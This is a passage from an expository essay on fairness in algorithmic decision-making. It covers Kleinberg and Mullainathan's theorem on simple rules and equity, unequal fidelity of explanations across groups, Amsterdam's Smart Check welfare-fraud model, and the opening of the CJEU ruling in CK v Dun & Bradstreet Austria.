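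Most participants were paid online workers, who were not typical of the people such systems affect. In the reoffending experiment, 79% of the workers described themselves as white, although the experiment was about whether a model treated Black defendants fairly. Rasel and colleagues think research on perceived fairness focuses too much on Western countries, and they surveyed university students in Bangladesh about services such as ride-sharing and targeted advertising.

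Most of the measures were ratings on a scale, which may not predict whether people would appeal, complain or accept the decision. The experiment with biographies also recorded what people did. Participants overrode the model more often when they thought it was unfair, but their ratings did not help identify which recommendations were wrong.

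## Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem on simple rules and equity

Rudin recommends interpretable models because people can check them directly, without a post-hoc explanation that may mislead. Many people also hope that a simple rule will be fairer, even if it is less accurate. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under certain assumptions, a simple rule is both less accurate and less equitable than a more complex rule could be. Their theorem concerns the form of the rule, unlike the impossibility proofs, which concern conflicts between fairness criteria.

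### Applicants, cells and averages

The theorem is about an institution, such as a college or an employer, that ranks applicants and admits them from the top down. Each applicant has a list of features, such as good or poor grades, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Each also has a true value $f$, which represents whatever the institution is looking for. Applicants with the same features have the same value, regardless of group.

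D's disadvantage is that fewer of its members have the features that go with high values. If $\mu(x,A)$ is the share of all applicants who belong to A and have features $x$, the exact condition is

$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)} \quad\text{whenever } f(x) > f(x').$$

In other words, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises at every step up in value.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the average true value of its members. Each cell fixes some features and leaves the others open, like "good grades, any essay". Decision trees and rules that drop some features both have this form. At least one cell must combine people with different values, since otherwise the rule simplifies nothing.

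Efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of people admitted, and better on both for at least one such number.

### The two results

The first result is that for every simple rule, some more complicated rule is both more accurate and more equitable. An institution that uses a simple rule is therefore not trading accuracy for equity.

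The second result is that if a rule ignores group membership and puts people with different values in the same cell, adding group membership makes the rule more efficient and less equitable. An institution that knew everyone's true value would gain nothing from also knowing their group. Simplifying gives it a reason to use group membership, which disadvantages members of D.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 100 people from each group apply with equal grades, and that 60 of the A applicants and 30 of the D applicants have written strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a value of 10 and the others a value of 4. If the college ignores the essays, everyone gets the average score of 6.7. If it then looks at group membership, the average is 7.6 for A and 5.8 for D, so all the A applicants move ahead. The college could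 instead pick out the 30 strong essays from D, rank their writers first and leave everyone else in one cell. With 50 places, and a draw among people with equal scores, the expected results are:

| Ranking rule | Average value of those admitted | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore essays** | 6.7 | 50% |
| **Ignore essays but use group membership** | 7.6 | 0% |
| **D's 30 strong essays first, then everyone else** | 8.4 | 76% |
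| **Read all essays** | 10 | 33% |

The third rule does better than the first on both measures. Reading all the essays gives the highest average value, but it gives D a smaller share of places than a draw among all the applicants would. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point with their own example. The theorem shows that some more complicated rule is better on both measures, but that rule may not be the most accurate one.

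Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect the second result to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. After the policies took effect, racial disparities in callbacks increased. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

In extreme cases, group membership can be more useful than a real qualification. Suppose a job requires passing at least two of three tests, and that A applicants have a 90% chance of passing each test while D applicants have a 10% chance. The groups are the same size, and the employer hires half of all applicants. If it looks only at one test result, 91% of the people it hires will be qualified. If it looks only at group membership and hires everyone from A, 97% will be. Group membership has no effect on whether a person qualifies, but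 it carries information about all three tests. This effect requires a very large gap between the groups and disappears if the pass rates are closer than about 71% and 29%.

### How the proof works

The second result follows from the disadvantage condition. Whenever a cell contains several kinds of applicants from both groups, the A applicants in it have a higher average value than the D applicants. Splitting the cell by group therefore raises the A applicants' score and lowers the D applicants' score. The institution then admits higher-value applicants earlier, and fewer of those it admits come from D.

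To prove the first result, Kleinberg and Mullainathan look for applicants the institution could move to a better place in the ranking. If a simple rule has a mixed cell, meaning one with applicants from both groups, that cell contains the same kinds of applicants from each group. The institution can then take a few of the D applicants with the highest value in that cell and rank them separately, at their true value. They move forward in the ranking, which raises both efficiency and equity. The institution moves only a few so that the average value of the remaining applicants barely changes and their cell keeps its place.

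The difficult case is a rule in which every cell that combines different values contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some A applicants must then score higher than D applicants with identical features. Since these people have the same true value, at least one of the scores is wrong. If the true value is at least as high as both scores, the institution can move some of the D applicants forward. If it is no higher than either score, the institution can move some of the A applicants back. If it lies between them, the institution can put some people from each group in a new cell at the true value.

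These improvements can treat people from the same group with identical records differently, because the institution moves only some of them. For a slightly broader class of rules, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which every improvement does this. A rejected applicant could not tell from her record why someone from her group with the same record was admitted.

### The limits of the theorem

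Equity here means only a larger share for D, with no upper limit, so it differs from equalized odds. In the essay example, the draw gives everyone a 25% chance of a place, which satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds. The third rule violates both criteria because it admits every strong writer from D but only about 12% of the strong writers from A. Reading all the essays satisfies equalized odds because it admits 56% of the strong writers in each group and nobody else. Someone who cares about equalized odds would reject the third rule even though it counts as an improvement.

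The theorem isn't about calibration either, although the two are related. When the college ignores essays, applicants who score 6.7 have an average value of 7.6 in group A and 5.8 in group D. Without reading the essays, the college can remove this difference only by using group membership, as in Hedden's example of the unlabelled coins.

Another limitation is that the improved rule may use group membership, as the third rule does. An American lender could not lawfully treat women and men this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the disadvantage may instead relate to where people live or which schools they attended, which institutions often consider in order to help applicants. They also argue that lawmakers need to know what they give up by banning the use of group membership. In *SoK*, a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023)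 describe a later extension of the theorem to yes-or-no predictions, which also improves models by splitting cells for selected subgroups.

The disadvantage condition requires more than a lower average for D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a case in which A has the higher average value (0.182 against 0.174) but D has more of the best applicants. The rule uses only one of two features. D's average is higher both among people who have that feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people who lack it (0.05 against 0.047). Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adding group membership to the rule then helps D, and the resulting rule is simple but cannot be strictly improved.

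The proof also assumes that the institution knows the true values. In practice, it must estimate them from past records, and an average based on a few people is unreliable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that a simpler model often predicts new cases better for this reason. If the records are biased, using smaller cells can also reproduce the bias more precisely.

It is also unclear how far the theorem counts against interpretable models in particular. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether it extends to linear models, which add up weighted features as a scorecard does. Their general version covers any rule that ignores group membership, combines people with different values and scores them by their average, so a model with thousands of cells can meet that description as easily as a three-line rule. The theorem doesn't quantify either one's loss, so we need measurements to find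 out whether simplicity does much harm.

### Auditing a scorecard

Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that a simple rule may be easier to check for bias. The city of Amsterdam, for example, built an interpretable model to look for welfare fraud. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) argue that readable weights make unfairness easier to find and correct, whereas post-hoc explanations are unreliable for this purpose.

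Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*: a scorecard that predicts credit card defaults in Taiwan. It adds 5 points for each of two payment delays and 2 points each for a third delay, a university education, a high payment amount and being a woman. It predicts default if the total is above 10. A woman with only the two 5-point delays scores 12 and is predicted to default, while a man with the same record scores 10 and is not. Anyone can find this problem by reading the scorecard, without any customer data.

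An auditor of a secret model has to choose test cases and look at the outputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains that this cannot prove the model is fair, because a company could build one that behaves fairly on the cases an auditor is likely to try but discriminates against real customers. Publishing the scorecard prevents this if the company actually uses it. But a short scorecard may still contain a proxy for sex or race, and the weights don't show how strongly the proxy is related to either.

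### Accuracy and fairness in practice

Langlade and colleagues also measured how much room short scorecards leave for fairness. For each limit on the number of weights, they used a solver to find the scorecards that most favoured each group while remaining nearly as accurate as the best one. A scorecard could lose at most a fifth of the best one's advantage in accuracy over always making the same guess. They trained the scorecards on samples of 500 people and tested for statistical parity by comparing the share of each group that received a positive prediction.

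Every scorecard with fewer than 20 weights predicted high incomes for a larger share of men than of women. On the COMPAS data, scorecards with five weights flagged Black defendants at a rate at least 18.7 percentage points higher than that for all other defendants. Part of that gap reflects different base rates in the records. The income result depended on the fairness criterion. Under equal opportunity, which considers only people who really had high incomes, a short scorecard could favour either sex.

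The evidence from credit defaults is weaker. Among scorecards with at most nine weights that lost no more than a tenth of the best one's advantage, even the one most favourable to women flagged them 0.9 points more often than men on average. Langlade and colleagues conclude that such scorecards unavoidably disadvantage women, but the 0.9-point gap had a standard deviation of 10.8 points across the five samples, so its direction is uncertain. With 15 weights and the same accuracy limit, the gap ranged from 21.5 points against women to 12 points against men. Limiting the number of weights therefore ruled out some of the most unfair scorecards as well as some of the fairest.

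The type of interpretable model mattered too. Decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can rejoin, offered a much wider range of outcomes with only four tests. But each test could combine many features, so a diagram with four tests is not necessarily easier to follow than a model with nine weights.

Other studies have also found that the loss from making a model interpretable varies. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) reports that short decision trees often lose only a little accuracy, and that results vary widely with the method used to make a model fair. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment in which varying the number of features showed a complicated trade-off that depended on how closely the protected characteristic was related to the other features and to the outcome. Datta and colleagues doubt that there is a general trade-off between accuracy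 and interpretability.

A developer who trains a complex model and stops at the first accurate version may not get the extra fairness possible under the theorem. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), deliberately searching among equally accurate models can make predictions much fairer. The search matters as much as the complexity, and a developer can also search among simple models.

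Making a model fairer can make it harder to understand. Ferry and colleagues point out that some methods transform the input data so much that features such as income no longer have their ordinary meaning. Others correct a model's outputs afterwards, so that even a readable scorecard no longer explains the final decision.

### Readable rules for only some people

Some developers try to keep both advantages by using readable rules for part of the population and a complex model for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, examined which people the readable rules cover. One such model for the COMPAS data has three rules. Two of them together predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with three or fewer earlier crimes. The third predicts reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest, which combines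 many decision trees, is used for everyone else. The readable rules therefore never apply to a defendant under 24, whatever their record.

The researchers trained thousands of these hybrid models with four methods on three datasets. For each model, they compared the share of each group whose decisions came from the readable rules. In several settings the largest gap was close to 100 percentage points, so the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. The gaps were usually widest when the rules and the complex model both handled a substantial share of cases. In the COMPAS data, one method generally used the readable rules less often for Black defendants than for other defendants.

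Much of this inequality was avoidable. When the researchers capped the gap at five points during training, the gaps on new COMPAS cases also shrank considerably, with little change in accuracy. But the cap did not make the choice of who got a readable decision any less arbitrary. Of two equally accurate models, one could still decide a person's case with a rule she could read and the other with a random forest.

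### Explanations that fit one group better

Post-hoc explanations are simplifications too. Many come from a small model trained to imitate a large one, either on all cases or only on cases similar to the one being explained. Researchers often measure the quality of the imitation, called fidelity, as the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer.

High average fidelity can hide poor fidelity for a small group. Suppose a small model agrees with a bank's large one on 95% of 900 applicants from one group but only 75% of 100 applicants from another. Overall fidelity is 93%, although a quarter of the second group would get an explanation that does not match the bank's decision. Training for high average fidelity puts little weight on fitting these 100 people well. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that a simple approximation works badly where there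 are few similar people to learn from, or where the large model's behaviour changes sharply. Minority groups are often in this position, so they can get worse explanations even if the large model is unbiased.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity for four explanation methods and four datasets. One of the methods was LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the large model's behaviour around a single case. When LIME explained a neural network, a type of model that is hard to read directly, the gaps in percentage points were as follows:

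| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst-served group, below the overall average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High income** | Women and men | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| **Passing the bar exam** | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| **Death in intensive care** | Women and men | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| **Reoffending** | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps were large for incomes and the bar exam but small for the other two predictions. The worst-served group wasn't always a minority. In the income data, one sex was 20.6 points behind the other but only 6.9 points below the overall average, so it must have made up about two thirds of the people.

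Gaps were generally larger with fewer features, both for LIME and for SHAP, another method that shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. With all the features, SHAP reproduced the large models exactly and had no gap. This resembles the theorem in that leaving out features harmed some groups more than others, but here it made explanations less accurate rather than reducing anyone's chance of admission.

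Unequal fidelity can also mislead an auditor who uses the small model to check the large one for bias. Let $G$ be men's approval rate minus women's, and let $m$ be the small model's approval rate minus the large model's within one sex. Then

$$G_{\text{small}} - G_{\text{large}} = m_{\text{men}} - m_{\text{women}}.$$

Suppose the large model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the small one approves 55% and 50%. The small model's approval rate is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, so the auditor sees a gap of 5 points instead of 20.

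Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by training the explanation models differently. Giving extra weight to cases that LIME first got wrong helped on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data. Training decision trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. The researchers recommend telling users about any gaps that remain.

The researchers also simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation for each applicant. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly about women and men. They estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 applications a year could get the wrong decision for this reason. The estimate is only a rough guide because the officer was simulated and the assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task.

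### Requirements for fair explanations

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* starts from a general principle. Among people who are alike in every relevant respect, the explanations they get should not depend on their group. If $E$ is the explanation and $x$ stands for the relevant features, then

$$P(E \mid x, A=a) = P(E \mid x, A=b)$$

for any two groups $a$ and $b$. A bank would violate this if it approved two applicants with identical finances but gave much more weight to one applicant's debts because of her race. Both applicants get the loan, so a comparison of approval rates would miss the problem.

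The survey derives five requirements from this principle and considers whether different kinds of explanation can meet them:

| Requirement | Post-hoc explanation | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar people from different groups get similar explanations** | Partly | Yes |
| **Changing only a person's group leaves the explanation almost the same** | No | Yes |
| **Explanations follow a similar pattern in every group** | Partly | Yes |
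| **Acting on an explanation takes equal effort on average in every group** | Partly | Yes |
| **Every group is equally able to understand, challenge and use explanations** | No | Partly |

"Yes" means only that a developer can build an interpretable model that meets the requirement. The Taiwanese scorecard is easy to read but fails the second requirement because it assigns a higher risk of default for being a woman. No existing measure covers the fifth requirement, which researchers would have to test with people from the groups concerned.

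The third requirement is open to the same objection as statistical parity. If more people in one group have large debts, debt will appear more often in accurate explanations for that group, and a bank could equalise the rates only by giving some applicants inaccurate reasons. The fourth is hard to meet even with a very simple rule. If a bank requires an income of £45,000, people in a group that mostly earns £25,000 need a much larger increase in income to qualify than people in a group that mostly earns £40,000, however clearly the bank explains the rule.

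## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair and explainable welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a model that people could read and that would treat different groups fairly. From 2019 its welfare department developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to pick out benefit applications that might contain serious errors or fraud. Officials had in mind the recent childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children.

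Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find more errors among those it did investigate. More than half of its investigations of applications found nothing wrong. A flag from Smart Check did not mean a rejection, but investigators might then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home, and she might wait longer for her money.

### Fifteen lookup tables

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those scoring above 0.56. These details come from the Pulitzer Center and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model through a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing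 applicants' records, so Lighthouse wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones. This was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model introduced in *InterpretML* (2019). It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$s = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

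$\beta_0$ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each function $f_j$ works as a lookup table that gives the contribution for any value of feature $j$. The second formula turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Some explainable boosting machines also have tables for pairs of features.

The learning program fills in the tables by cycling through the features many times. At each step, it uses a small decision tree to slightly correct one feature's table and reduce the model's remaining errors. Because each correction is so small, the order of the features doesn't matter, and the method works better with features that tend to rise together. The values in a table can also follow any pattern. For example, the risk might rise with the number of addresses up to three and then level off, which a scorecard with a fixed number of points per address cannot represent.

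Suppose, using invented numbers, that an applicant has a starting value of −0.2. Her earlier benefits contribute −0.3, her assets +0.5, her four addresses +0.4 and the other twelve features −0.1 in total. The sum of 0.3 gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags her. If she had only three addresses, contributing +0.2, her score would be 0.52 and the model would not flag her. An official can therefore give both a list of the features' influences and a counterfactual explanation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations exact because they use the model's own arithmetic, not a second model's approximation of it.

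The contributions are only estimates, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) points out that the usual graphs of them show no margin of error. Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so its estimate for an unusual number of addresses may be based on very few people. It is also unclear whether Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem on simple rules applies to such a model.

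### Four ways to count wrong flags

Lighthouse published these figures for the city's first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **Wrongly flagged, among those flagged** | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| **Wrongly flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate)** | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group** | 13.70% | 17.68% |

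Non-Dutch applicants are at a disadvantage in three of the four rows. The exception is the second row, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Predictive parity would require the two figures in that row to be equal.

The base rate here is the share of applications that city staff judged worth investigating. Dividing the last row of the table by the third gives the share that did not warrant investigation, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates were therefore 47% and 60%, and because these differ, the impossibility proofs apply. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so some of the difference may come from how staff applied it.

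The last row is the first row multiplied by the second:

$$\frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{whole group}} = \frac{\text{flagged}}{\text{whole group}} \times \frac{\text{wrongly flagged}}{\text{flagged}}.$$

For Dutch applicants, 34.58% of 39.60% is 13.7%, and for non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% of 33.33% is 17.7%. If two groups match in both the second and last rows, they must also have the same flag rate, unless the model makes no wrong flags. A city that wants to spread wrong flags evenly across groups and make flags equally reliable for each group therefore also has to aim for statistical parity.

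All three can hold at once even when base rates differ. Suppose the model flags 40% of each group and 35% of the flags in each group are wrong, so it wrongly flags 14% of each group. If 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch applications warrant investigation, the error rates differ. The false positive rate is 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants, and the model misses 45% of the Dutch applications that warrant investigation and 57% of the non-Dutch ones.

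### Why the city chose the last row

Amsterdam decided to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. The city was mainly concerned about the harm of needless investigations and wanted all groups to bear that harm equally. It rejected the second row because it saw it as a measure of how efficiently the model predicts, which gives little information about the effect on vulnerable groups.

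The criterion is also easier to calculate, because a city needs to know only how many people applied and how many of the flagged applications turned out to be fine. The false positive rate requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were fine, and a city normally has no reason to investigate those.

But the criterion measures the burden on a group as a whole, including people whose applications warranted investigation. A non-Dutch applicant who has filled in everything correctly is more likely to care about the third row. In the example with 14% in both groups, she would still have a 35% risk of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for an equally careful Dutch applicant. The city's choice is defensible if the harm falls on communities, for instance because investigations make migrants distrust the welfare office, but it is harder to defend to an individual applicant like her.

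### Reweighting the records

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's criterion, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they wrongly picked out women and Dutch nationals more often, roughly the opposite pattern.

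The city found these gaps by counting the model's mistakes in each group, as ProPublica had done with COMPAS. They could not have been found by reading the model's 15 tables, because a table can show that a fourth address raises the score, but not whether migrants are more likely to have four addresses.

To remedy this, the city reweighted the training records so that the learning program would treat some past cases as if there had been more of them and others as if there had been fewer. Among applications that had warranted investigation, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other applications.

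Suppose the records contain 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western applications and 60 of the non-Western ones warranted investigation. The city could weight each of those 40 Western applications by 1.25 and each of the other 60 by about 0.83, so that both sets count as 50. It would do the same for the non-Western applications by weighting the 60 that warranted investigation by about 0.83 and the other 40 by 1.25. In the weighted records, nationality no longer helps predict whether an application warranted investigation, so a feature that was useful mainly as a stand-in for nationality loses much of its influence. The model doesn't need a new applicant's nationality as an input.

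Reweighting corrects the records if past caseworkers were too suspicious of migrants, but if the recorded difference between migrants and others was real, it makes the records less accurate in exchange for a more even burden. The city couldn't tell how much of each it was doing. The weights also make a score harder to explain, because the +0.4 for four addresses would then reflect both what happened in past cases and how the city chose to weight them.

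In the test data, reweighting made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth checking. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that parents caring for children full-time already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that reweighting widened the gap. A city spokesperson later said that the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

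Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He wrote to officials that a model with equal figures for migrants and non-migrants could still be unfair to migrant women, and one with equal figures for migrant women could still be unfair to those in certain postcodes. Each further division also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes gaps harder to detect.

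### The pilot of 2023

The city then piloted the model on real applications. Sources disagree about the dates, but April to August 2023 has the best support. Çapkurt (2025) gives these dates in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, drawing on the city's final evaluation. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, gives the same dates. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry about Smart Check, gives April to July, but these are probably the planned dates, because the entry treats the pilot's outcome as still unknown. Lighthouse gives June to August, and Pulitzer Center gives March as the intended start.

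Smart Check flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications it assessed, or 26%, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off for flagging, a score of 0.56, was too low for real use. The model was trained on data about people whom caseworkers already suspected, more than half of whom had warranted investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants.

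It would not have explained the new bias. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Both gaps had reversed since the first tests, although the city had never tried to correct the one between women and men.

Chance may account for part of this. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrong flags for women and 92 for men. A gap at least that large would occur roughly one time in seven even if the model treated both sexes alike. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the city's bias analysis was inconclusive. Numbers this small support that finding better than Lighthouse's firmer statement that new biases had emerged.

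The accounts also conflict on how well the model performed. Çapkurt and Openresearch.amsterdam, following the city's evaluation, report that it was better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating, and Openresearch.amsterdam adds that it produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse, using totals supplied by the city, found that investigations mostly increased while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The data don't allow a confident choice between these accounts. According to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could not be compared over the same months, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

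In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. (Lighthouse's overview dates the decision to stop to the autumn of 2024, but its detailed methodology also gives November 2023.) Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted Groot Wassink's reason but would have liked about another year of testing. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimize the harmful kinds.

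### Whether fixing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse also says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, which it compares to a game of whack-a-mole. It considers this mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ.

The proofs don't establish that. They show that certain criteria cannot all hold exactly, and say nothing about which way one gap moves when another shrinks. Lighthouse's own figures supply a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random:

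| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, a third of flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| **Wrongly flagged, among those flagged** | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| **False positive rate** | 25.9% | 43.9% | 29.3% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group** | 13.7% | 17.7% | 11.8% |
| **Missed, among those who warranted investigation (false negative rate)** | 56% | 41% | 61% |

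Four of the five gaps between the groups shrink, and the fifth stays the same. This would be a bad policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and lets more errors through at random. But it shows that improving fairness by one definition need not worsen it by another. Better predictions could narrow several gaps without these drawbacks.

Lighthouse found that after reweighting in Amsterdam, the gap in false positives narrowed while the gap in the reliability of flags grew. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable. When a model flags only the highest-scoring cases in a group, the remaining flags are usually even more reliable, which widens the gap. This is a common result of moving a threshold, and a city should expect it, although it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

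There is also no proof that the worse outcome for parents was unavoidable, though Lighthouse treats it as a second necessary trade-off. It depends on which features parents and migrants share, and the city might have avoided some of it by including parenthood in the tests.

### Objections that a readable model could answer

The people Smart Check would assess had a say through the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021, city staff presented the model, its features and its bias analysis to the council. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It objected that using year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic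 control.

Explainability helped with the first objection. The developers could say which features the model used, so council members could point to the ones they thought unacceptable, and the city removed age and some others before the pilot. This fits the results of the experiments on explanations.

A readable model could do little to answer the second objection, which would apply to any system that searched everyone's records for a few offenders. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said of Smart Check, "we distrusted it from the start". De Koning believed the council would never have approved it because its members were too afraid of another scandal. That may be true, but their fear does not make the argument about proportionality wrong. The city went ahead without persuading them.

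De Zwart's deepest objection was also to the algorithm's purpose. He doubted that a government may use records of past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop because nobody had shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Amnesty International similarly wants a ban on all risk profiling by public authorities, and wants them to stop using it without waiting for the ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

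The city was more open than most. It published an entry in the Algorithm Register and gave journalists the model itself. But city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the many technical checks had hidden political questions, such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. Officials had settled one such question, the choice among the four rows of Lighthouse's table, before the elected council heard of the model.

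It is also unclear whether applicants received the explanations. The application form told people about Smart Check and let them opt out, though nobody did. When the model flagged someone, a staff member went through six questions. According to Çapkurt, the first was whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The staff member could therefore examine the reasons for the flag and could decide against an investigation. Çapkurt could not establish from the published documents whether applicants learned why they had been flagged, although the Netherlands' highest court for social security cases expects authorities to be able to explain an extra check to the person concerned.

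Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, had feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Even if the official could easily read the model, an applicant who never received her list of contributions would have had little reason to think his fear was misplaced.

Stopping the project did not remove the bias the city had found in its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that returning to the old process was also a decision, since that process had biases of its own. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always held that view. Unlike the model, a caseworker's judgement has no tables to inspect or weights to adjust. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

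## CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the European right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. She spent years trying to find out why the assessment had gone against her. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in her case on what people can demand to know about such decisions.

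CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

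### A good score and a refusal

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, and the City of Vienna had to enforce it. The city decided that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new, so she took the case back to court.

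The company also appeared to have told her something untrue. The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK would need: the data about her that the company had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. Suppose a company averages three factors and requires an average of at least 50. Nina, a customer, gets 70 for her age, 20 for her neighbourhood and 45 for having lived at her address for three years, so her average is 45. If the company tells her only that the factors count equally, she cannot tell which one lowered her average. With everything on the expert's list, she could recalculate her average and see that anyone with two to five years at an address also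 gets 45 for that factor.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could then check whether the company had described its method truthfully.

### What the company must explain

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex.

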